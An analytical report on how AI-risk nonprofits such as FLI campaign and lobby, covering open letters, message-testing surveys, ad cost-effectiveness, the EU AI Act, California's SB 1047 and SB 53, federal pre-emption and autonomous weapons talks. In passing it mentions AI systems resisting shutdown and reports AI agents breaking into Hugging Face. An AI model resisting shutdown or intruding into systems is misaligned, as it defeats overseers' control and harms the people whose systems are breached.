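Advertising is supposed to make voters care more about an issue. Political scientists call an issue's rank among the public's concerns its *salience*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that public opinion matters most on salient issues, while insiders such as industry lobbyists largely decide the rest. In polls, most people favour strong rules for AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health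 and unemployment as a concern. Advertisers may therefore not need to change anyone's mind about AI if they can get people who already agree with them to care more.

Films and podcasts reach fewer people than a big advertising campaign but hold their attention for longer. A half-hour video can explain why an AI system might resist being switched off, which is hard to do in a 30-second advert. Some viewers may join the field. Abramovitch reports in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that a few people credited their careers in AI safety at least partly to the videos of Robert Miles, an early YouTuber on the subject.

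### Three public statements

The three statements differ in what they asked for and in who signed them.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | FLI | Center for AI Safety | FLI |
| Request | AI labs should stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
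| Signatures | 31,810 | Hundreds of experts and public figures | 134,015 by June 2026 |
| Well-known signers | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry |
| Result | No pause | No specific action to carry out | No ban so far |

Some supporters of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) never expected a pause. Elon Musk said in June 2023 that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to one and had signed "for the record", according to Fortune (2023). Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark talked to MIT Technology Review (2023) about shifting the Overton window, the range of opinions considered respectable. It is easier to claim success at that than at securing a pause, because nobody can say exactly where the window was before.

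The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, writes that it set off a global debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) makes the more modest claim that the letter helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because the letter came out only about four months after ChatGPT and about a week after GPT-4. Many people were seeing for the first time what these systems could do, and some would have become worried without the letter.

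The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction statement made no specific demand, so it avoided the arguments that a demand invites. Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, had criticized the pause letter but signed this statement two months later. The heads of the companies that FLI had asked to pause also signed. A statement without a demand can attract much more eminent signers, but a government can agree with it fully without having to do anything.

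Trippenbach and colleagues think the extinction statement won more public and press attention than any similar effort, but they find little sign that it made the public more interested in regulating AI. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, though searches are a poor test of a statement aimed at experts and officials. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how the public discusses risk, notes that existential risk from AI had come up in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The statements may have helped bring the subject up there, but the new chatbots probably did too.

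By 2025 FLI was looking for politically diverse signers as well as expert ones. Its announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists both Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as signers. Hinton signed this statement too. A ban on superintelligence is in one way a smaller demand than the 2023 pause, because it applies to systems nobody has built yet and would leave today's products on sale.

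The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures on the statement, and the total on the Future of Life Institute's website later grew to more than four times the pause letter's. But anyone can sign online, so the total partly measures how many people heard about the statement. The well-known signatories are better evidence that the worry has spread beyond technical experts.

### From extinction to children and jobs

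FLI's next campaign hardly mentioned catastrophe. In February 2026 it launched "Protect What's Human", an $8 million series of ads that cost more than FLI spent on all marketing and communications in 2025. Combs's *'Protect what's human'* describes two 60-second films. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and adds that machines can't raise children. The other is about the hands that built America, and ends with a call to "regulate AI". Neither slogan mentions a bill, which helps keep the cost outside FLI's lobbying limit.

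Megan Garcia endorsed the campaign. Her son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.ai, and she sued that company and Google, which later settled. Her story is about something that has already happened, so the audience doesn't have to trust a forecast, as they would with a warning about superintelligence.

A month later FLI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) with a large coalition. It contains 33 principles on human control, monopolies, family life, liberty and the legal responsibility of AI companies. The ban on superintelligence is only one of them, and the word "extinction" doesn't appear. Supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. A teachers' union has much more reason to campaign on children and chatbots than on superintelligence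 alone.

The number of supporting organisations overstates the coalition's size. The list repeats several names and includes many tiny businesses. Some other supporters already had ties to FLI. For example, Windfall Trust shares a director with FLI, and Encode has received an FLI grant. The unions and religious groups matter far more, since they have members and political influence that FLI lacks.

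FLI still wants superintelligence banned and says so in the declaration. However, allies who joined to protect children might be satisfied with a law on children's chatbots and lose interest in the rest. MIRI, which thinks only a worldwide halt would prevent disaster, would see little value in a coalition that stopped there. FLI is betting that people who start to care about AI because of children's safety will also support action on superintelligence.

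### Which messages persuade people?

Trippenbach and colleagues partly tested that kind of bet. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before FLI released the superintelligence statement, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from rating everything as important.

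Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups of respondents. People aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive to it and ranked it fourth. The messages about children gave the most consistent results, which suggests that their exact wording mattered less.

These results can help an advertiser choose between slogans, but they don't show that any slogan works. There was no control group that went without messages, and nobody checked whether respondents later signed a petition or called a politician. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work, but they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics. A popular message about jobs might therefore produce less political pressure than its score suggests.

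The researchers also had a stake in the answer, because their organisations work on AI campaigns and policy. They attribute the weak result for existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but they didn't test this explanation. People may instead have found extinction unlikely.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a stricter kind of test, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics of groups like FLI often argue. The first and third experiments used only Americans, and half of the people in the second were British.

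One group read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, participants instead rated the likelihood and impact of those harms. The third experiment included all three ratings.

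The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group. If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative.

| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
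| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means that chance could easily explain the difference once the researchers allowed for their many comparisons. The one negative result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. People who had just read about extinction still worried more about present harms.

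This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a person who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't study whether extinction takes up legislators' time, newspaper space and foundation money that would otherwise go to other subjects. That could happen even if every reader stayed just as worried about those subjects.

The experiments also suggest that a campaign can expect only a small change from a single message. Five alarming headlines shifted people's answers by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the effect was less certain when the researchers used a ten-point scale. Because people read the headlines only once, the experiment can't show whether the change lasts or whether hearing the same message for months would add to it.

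### Did campaigns change opinion, or did events?

FLI uses polls to argue that the public is on its side. In October 2025 its polling showed that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development (Fortune, 2025). Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This is too strong, because people who didn't choose the status quo may have been unsure or have wanted something milder than a ban.

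The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports similar results. Of 1,004 likely voters surveyed on 19 and 20 February, 69% agreed with a ban until there was a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. Most other principles had more support; for example, 83% wanted an off switch for powerful systems, and 77% wanted to stop companies from exploiting children through emotional attachment.

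In the February poll, voters preferred FLI's general vision to its opposite by 80% to 10%, and even Trump voters preferred it by 73% to 14%. This is the poll's most impressive result but also its least informative, because the first option combined human control, privacy, protection for children and responsibility for harm, while the second was about moving fast and avoiding "heavy rules". Someone who cared only about protecting children could easily have picked the first without wanting a ban on anything. The poll is better evidence that worry about AI crosses party lines than that voters want any particular law.

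The apparent rise in support for a ban, from 64% to 69% in four months, probably isn't a real trend. The first poll surveyed adults and the second surveyed likely voters, the wording differed, and the second had a margin of error of 4.7 points. The advertisements had also started before the second poll, so it isn't a clean measure of opinion before the campaign.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people worried about losing control of AI in polls from 2023 and 2025. Other surveys they cite differ, with some showing less concern about harm and some showing more optimism. If the big statements of 2023 had caused a large and lasting rise in fear, it would probably be easier to see. However, the polls might not show a rise in spring 2023 if the first of them came after it.

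Events may have had a clearer effect. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. The pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit had produced no comparable rise. Searches don't show whether people changed their minds, but the timing suggests that a harmful product did more to interest the public in regulation than several years of warnings.

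Fears about jobs are harder to trace to one cause. In the June 2025 survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on employment, even though American unemployment was only about 4%. Some of them had probably used AI at work, and others had heard predictions of mass unemployment, including from the heads of AI companies. Nonprofits contributed to the worry but were probably not its main source.

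The incidents of 2026 make it harder to isolate the effect of outreach. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, five months after FLI began its advertisements. If worry is higher at the end of 2026 than it was in February, the break-in, new products, job losses and the campaign could all have contributed. A national poll can measure the total change but not how much each contributed.

A campaign can still affect how people understand an event. Someone who has heard warnings about losing control of AI may see the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of worse to come rather than as an ordinary hack. Events can also affect a campaign, as Garcia's role in the advertisements shows. A real death gave FLI a more convincing speaker than any expert on superintelligence.

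FLI could measure the effect of its advertisements fairly cheaply by showing them in some randomly chosen cities and not in others, then asking people in both groups of cities how much they cared about AI. National events would affect both groups, so any difference would come mainly from the advertisements. FLI doesn't seem to have published such a test. Without one, it can show how much it spent and how many people watched, but not what effect the $8 million had.

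### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch's 2025 analysis is an early attempt to compare the cost-effectiveness of different AI safety videos. He multiplies the total minutes people spent watching a channel by weights for how influential the audience is, how well the videos explain their message, and how far he agrees with it. He then divides by the cost to get "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. The cost includes unpaid work, and he subtracts any income from advertising or sponsors.

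| Way of getting attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels on YouTube | 150 to 300, after quality weights |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | About 8, or 24 with extra weight for American viewers |
| Paying to promote existing videos | About 8, before quality weights |
| Paying people an average global wage to watch | 10, before quality weights |

The channels look roughly 20 to 40 times cheaper than paid promotion, but much of that gap may come from the weights Abramovitch gave their audiences. He put the total cost of Robert Miles's channel at $1 million and its viewing time at 31.6 million minutes, which is about 32 minutes per dollar, or four times the figure for paid promotion. He then gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, where an average person counts as 1. Nearly everyone he asked named Miles first, which gave him some reason for a high weight, but another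 analyst could reasonably have chosen 3.

The underlying data were shaky too. One creator calculated that his short videos got 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, while Abramovitch had listed 18. He also pointed out that Abramovitch had compared the $500,000 cost of FLI's podcast with the 17 million views of FLI's whole YouTube channel. The podcast had only about a million views, while three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war had about 12 million. In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the same analysis on another site, Abramovitch defended his treatment of unpaid work but agreed that FLI's figures had a wide margin of error.

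A funder can use these estimates to question why one channel costs ten times as much as another, but not to rank channels with similar costs. If FLI spent nothing on production, its $8 million would buy about 64 million viewer-minutes at the price of paid promotion, enough for about one in five Americans to watch a 60-second advertisement once.

Advertising can still be worth its higher price because it also reaches voters who would never look for a video about AI safety. Many of the people who choose to watch such a video are already interested in the subject. Viewing time doesn't measure this difference in audience well, and it doesn't show whether anyone acted on what they saw.

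### Does alarm advertise the companies?

Some critics think that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their products seem extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors and customers. They also think the warnings shift attention from faults that companies could fix now to disasters that may never happen. The extinction statement strengthened these suspicions because heads of AI companies signed it. Some newspapers wondered whether these executives wanted publicity, or rules that would suit their companies better than smaller competitors.

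The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give the critics a little support. People who read about existential risk came to see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the main results don't show whether they also wanted to buy AI products or trusted the companies that make them. On the critics' other point, the experiments found no consistent sign that readers cared less about present harms.

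The objection also applies to some campaigns much more than others. A company can sign a sentence about global priorities without giving anything up, and may even look responsible for doing so. A ban on superintelligence would stop several companies from building what they say is their main goal, and the declaration's call for criminal penalties for some executives would be poor publicity for them. FLI's newer advertisements mostly avoid the problem, since a film about chatbots replacing friends and teachers doesn't make AI sound like a good investment.

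A warning may benefit companies and still be true. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that "fearmongering" about existential risk was unhelpful and that people should discuss present risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't establish how likely the disaster is or whether frightening the public is a sensible way to prevent it.

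## How do they lobby governments and international bodies, and what has come of it?

Public campaigns can make legislators more willing to listen, but someone still has to ask for a specific rule. Nonprofits working on AI risk have usually got part of what they asked for, though others were usually asking for it too. The EU's AI Act covers the models behind chatbots, which its first draft left out. California has a law on the most powerful models, but it is milder than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. Congress hasn't overridden the states' AI laws. After more than ten years of talks, there is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

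### How to tell whether lobbying worked

Lobbyists can rarely prove that they changed a law, because legislators hear from many people and seldom explain whose argument persuaded them. An outsider can still check what a group asked for, when it asked, and who else wanted the same thing. Comparing the request with the final text then shows how far the group got what it wanted, which political scientists call *preference attainment*. The hardest step is estimating what would have happened if the group had never asked.

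FLI, for example, made a small request about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. It wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent outsiders, according to *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) in the German Bundestag's lobby register. FLI registered the request on 26 June 2024, before work on the code had properly begun. The final code, published in July 2025, asks companies with the most powerful models to bring in independent evaluators, but it has exceptions, for instance when a company can't find anyone qualified.

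FLI asked for outside testing early and got most of what it wanted, but many safety researchers and other campaigners wanted it too. Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who led the drafting, had signed FLI's pause letter and already knew about the risks. The code would quite likely have included outside testing without FLI's lobbying. FLI may have made the clause a little stronger or more likely, but the evidence doesn't support a bigger claim.

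This method can make a group look more influential than it is, because the group can choose requests it expects to win. It also tends to miss successful lobbying against regulation. If a company persuades officials to leave out a rule, as industries often want, the final text will not show it.

### General-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their purpose. Software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk, while a spam filter didn't. The draft had no rules for a model without a single purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write a poem or rank job applicants. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, even though only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

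FLI argued in 2021 that the EU AI Act should cover general-purpose systems directly, and its Brussels staff kept lobbying for this. FLI also runs a newsletter about the Act and a website, the AI Act Explorer, that helps people navigate the text. FLI doesn't use either to lobby for particular clauses, but an official who relies on them may be more willing to take its calls.

The treatment of general-purpose AI changed a great deal over the next two and a half years.

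| Date | Version | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | None |
| November 2021 | First compromise text among the member states | Mentioned, mainly to exempt the makers |
| December 2022 | Member states' agreed position | Some of the high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Separate duties for makers of "foundation models" |
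| December 2023 | Political agreement on the final law | Documentation for nearly all models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful |

Member states were discussing general-purpose AI a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the discussion. Somebody had already convinced them that the draft had a gap, and FLI was one of the first groups to point it out. However, the first text to mention these models did roughly the opposite of what FLI wanted, so getting them mentioned was not in itself a success.

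Parliament would probably have written some rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT even if FLI had never opened an office in Brussels, because it would have been very awkward to pass an AI law that ignored the best-known AI product in the world. FLI and its allies most likely helped start the work sooner, which gave negotiators more time to develop the rules.

AI companies lobbied for weaker rules than the nonprofits wanted. In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and that the danger came from particular uses. In November 2023, just before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising AI start-ups, had lobbied against strict rules.

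Neither side got everything it wanted. The duties are binding, but a company can show that it meets them by following the code of practice. The heaviest duties apply by default only to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which spares most smaller developers. In its 2024 annual report, the Future of Life Institute calls the Act a milestone that it "helped shape", which is fair, though many others helped too.

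### Enforcement and the campaign to weaken the Act

Makers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the rules will change how companies build or test their models.

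Meanwhile, the companies have tried to loosen the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's rules on AI and personal data. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by a German group that campaigns against corporate influence, describes five workshops the Commission held while preparing the package. Of the 138 participants, 114 came from companies and nine from civil society organisations.

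An NGO analysis that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre republished argues that the Omnibus reflects the messages of the big technology companies. This argument also relies on preference attainment, so it needs the same caution as FLI's claims about the Act. The companies asked for weaker rules and the Commission proposed them. But Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had already named the AI Act as a target for deregulation in his September 2024 report on Europe's economy, and the Commission was also afraid of falling behind the United States and China. Attendance at the workshops is stronger evidence, because it shows whom the Commission chose to consult.

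The AI part of the package entered into force in July 2026. It delays the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, but leaves the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that mattered most to FLI, largely in place. Meta had complained that the original proposal "falls significantly short" and wanted a complete overhaul of Europe's digital rules, which the industry did not get.

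### California's two attempts

Nonprofits had much more control over the wording in California, where a bill's outside sponsors can help write it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored it with the youth campaign group Encode and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, which works mainly on economic policy. The bill was the main focus of FLI's American policy work that year.

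OpenAI, Google, Meta, several large investors and some well-known AI academics opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several, dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

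Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of academics to advise him on better rules. In its annual report, FLI predicted that similar efforts would succeed in time. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The AI policy newsletter Transformer called it his "big comeback" in *The AI midterms have already begun*.

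| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million | Training used more than 10^26 calculations; the main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent very serious harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents |
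| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and keep to them, while SB 1047 would have made them responsible for preventing disasters. This difference matters more than Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, which doesn't explain why he signed SB 53, because SB 53 also picks out models by the amount of computation used to train them. Many of the leading companies had already published safety plans, so SB 53 required much less of them, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom's academic advisers had also recommended more transparency, which made it easier for him to sign.

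This is the clearest case of nonprofit influence in American AI law. There would probably have been no SB 1047 in 2024 without the sponsors. If there had been no argument over the bill, Newsom would have had little reason to ask for expert advice, and California might well have had no law in 2025. But the sponsors had wanted companies to be legally responsible for preventing catastrophes, and they didn't get that.

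### The fight over state laws

Congress could override California's law through *pre-emption*, in which a federal law replaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large tax and spending bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban from the bill.

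AI safety groups had lobbied against the moratorium, but so had state attorneys general, governors of both parties and groups that campaign for children's safety. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, as instrumental in defeating it. She was worried about children and about her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. Concern about superintelligence had little to do with its defeat, and the moratorium would probably have failed even if no organisation concerned with extinction had lobbied against it.

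Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes the difficult choice safety groups faced after the vote. In October 2025 two policy writers, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, urged them to give up the state laws in return for federal rules on the most powerful models. Leicht expected child safety and jobs to draw attention away from catastrophic risk as more voters became interested in AI. The industry was also preparing to spend heavily on elections. On this view, safety groups would never again have as much bargaining power.

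Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought safety groups should hold out. Supporters of the moratorium hadn't found even 50 votes in the Senate, and a future attempt would probably need 60. If the groups abandoned the parents and workers who had helped defeat the moratorium, he argued, nobody would want to join them in the next fight. He was willing to accept a narrower deal, in which federal rules on transparency and perhaps testing would replace state rules on those subjects alone.

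President Trump first tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he used the order to threaten some states with the loss of broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the task force existed by May 2026, but the Commerce Department's review of "onerous" state laws had stalled.

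In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a list of principles for a federal law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), states would have kept their general laws on fraud and child protection but lost the power to regulate AI development. The plan would have protected much of what the child safety groups cared about and removed laws like SB 53, so it might have split the coalition the way Leicht expected.

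The next proposal was much closer to what safety groups wanted. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) summarises. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and pay for independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

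Much of this draft resembles SB 53. Both apply their main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, and both call the safety plan a "frontier AI framework". Both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. So many details match that the groups that sponsored SB 53 seem to have given Congress a starting point. The federal draft also restored the audits that those groups had failed to get in California.

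Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two weeks later Trahan proposed what Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) calls "floor preemption", in which the federal law would set a minimum standard. It would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force.

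Events so far support Hashim's advice. If safety groups had accepted a broad deal in 2025, they would have given up more than Trahan is now asking for. But nobody in 2025 could have counted on a large Democratic victory or the Hugging Face break-in, and the better deal has not become law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new Congress will have to start with a new bill in January, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need.

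People who all say they want some regulation still disagree about how to divide it between the federal government and the states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of issues such as fraud and children's safety. But he opposed even a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard and warned that small firms would struggle with 50 different sets of rules.

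### A treaty on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that whoever switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A remotely piloted drone doesn't count if a person chooses the target and decides to attack. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

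FLI wants a treaty that bans weapons outside meaningful human control and limits the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, want something very similar, so such a treaty would not be good evidence of FLI's influence in particular.

Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that covers mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 2024 supporters of a treaty tried to build support elsewhere. FLI took part in a conference in Freetown that April, where Sierra Leone brought West African governments together to agree on a common position in favour of a treaty. Later that month it attended a larger conference in Vienna, with more than 1,000 people and representatives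 of 144 states.

Supporters have also used the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution a year later arranged two days of consultations in New York. Each resolution first goes through a committee on disarmament, where 164 countries voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026.

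These votes are a rough test of FLI's claim that the two conferences advanced the momentum towards a treaty. Support was about the same after Freetown and Vienna as before, but it was already so high that it had little room to grow. The 2026 resolution was also stronger, since it called on countries to negotiate an instrument. The conferences may have helped governments stay united in support of a tougher text, which vote counts wouldn't show.

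The main test came in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference to review the Convention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a major military power, proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

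The talks ended in a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the Convention's members have agreed for the first time to work on an instrument, but any of them can still prevent it from becoming a treaty.

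### What a nonprofit can do when only governments vote

Nonprofits can help the governments that vote in disarmament talks in Geneva, though they have no vote themselves. A small country may have one or two diplomats covering every disarmament subject, and they are unlikely to be experts on AI. FLI wrote *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* for such diplomats. A clear explanation of how a weapon selects its targets can be more useful to a small delegation than to the American one, which has its own military experts.

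Nonprofits can also lobby governments at home, before their diplomats receive instructions. Germany wasn't among the seven countries that proposed negotiations in November, so FLI had not yet got the treaty talks it requests in its German register entry. German ministers may have become more sympathetic, but a nonprofit can't show that from the outcome in Geneva.

Campaigns can sometimes help governments leave a forum that isn't working. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the Geneva talks, mentions observers and former military officers who think countries should prepare to negotiate outside the Convention. Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 in separate talks, with campaign groups heavily involved. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons,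 it could still discourage other countries from buying them, but it would not bind the governments best able to build them.

Nonprofits have even less control over international summits. Before a summit in Seoul in May 2024, FLI published recommendations for governments. The summit produced voluntary safety promises from 16 technology companies and a declaration on international cooperation signed by 27 countries and the EU, but no binding rules. FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, said that goodwill alone was not enough.

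### Money and staff on each side

The companies have far more money for lobbying than FLI does. The table uses their latest filings in Washington and Brussels. The filings cover different periods, and companies declare the EU figures themselves.

| Organisation | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | US federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | $2.15m |
| Anthropic | US federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | $2.11m |
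| OpenAI | US federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | $1.53m |
| FLI | US federal lobbying, all filings up to March 2026 | About $0.45m |
| Meta | EU lobbying, latest declared year | Over €10m |
| Amazon | EU lobbying, latest declared year | €9m |
| Microsoft | EU lobbying, latest declared year | €7m |
| FLI | Whole European policy programme, 2024, including work that isn't lobbying | $1.57m |

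Anthropic spent more than four times as much on federal lobbying in three months as FLI reported in all its filings combined. Congress Wiki lists four Dentons lobbyists for FLI. According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, more than 3,500 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists. Most of those who lobbied on AI worked for businesses.

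The American figures are not strictly comparable. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia used the tax law's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the disclosure law's. The three amounts in the table add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. It may have added payments that outside lobbying firms reported separately, which would count some of the money twice.

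AI companies are spending more on lobbying, though the exact total is less clear. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025, and its 2026 spending had passed that level by September. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Older technology companies still spend more than these newcomers. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* notes that Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter and that Google regularly spends over $3 million.

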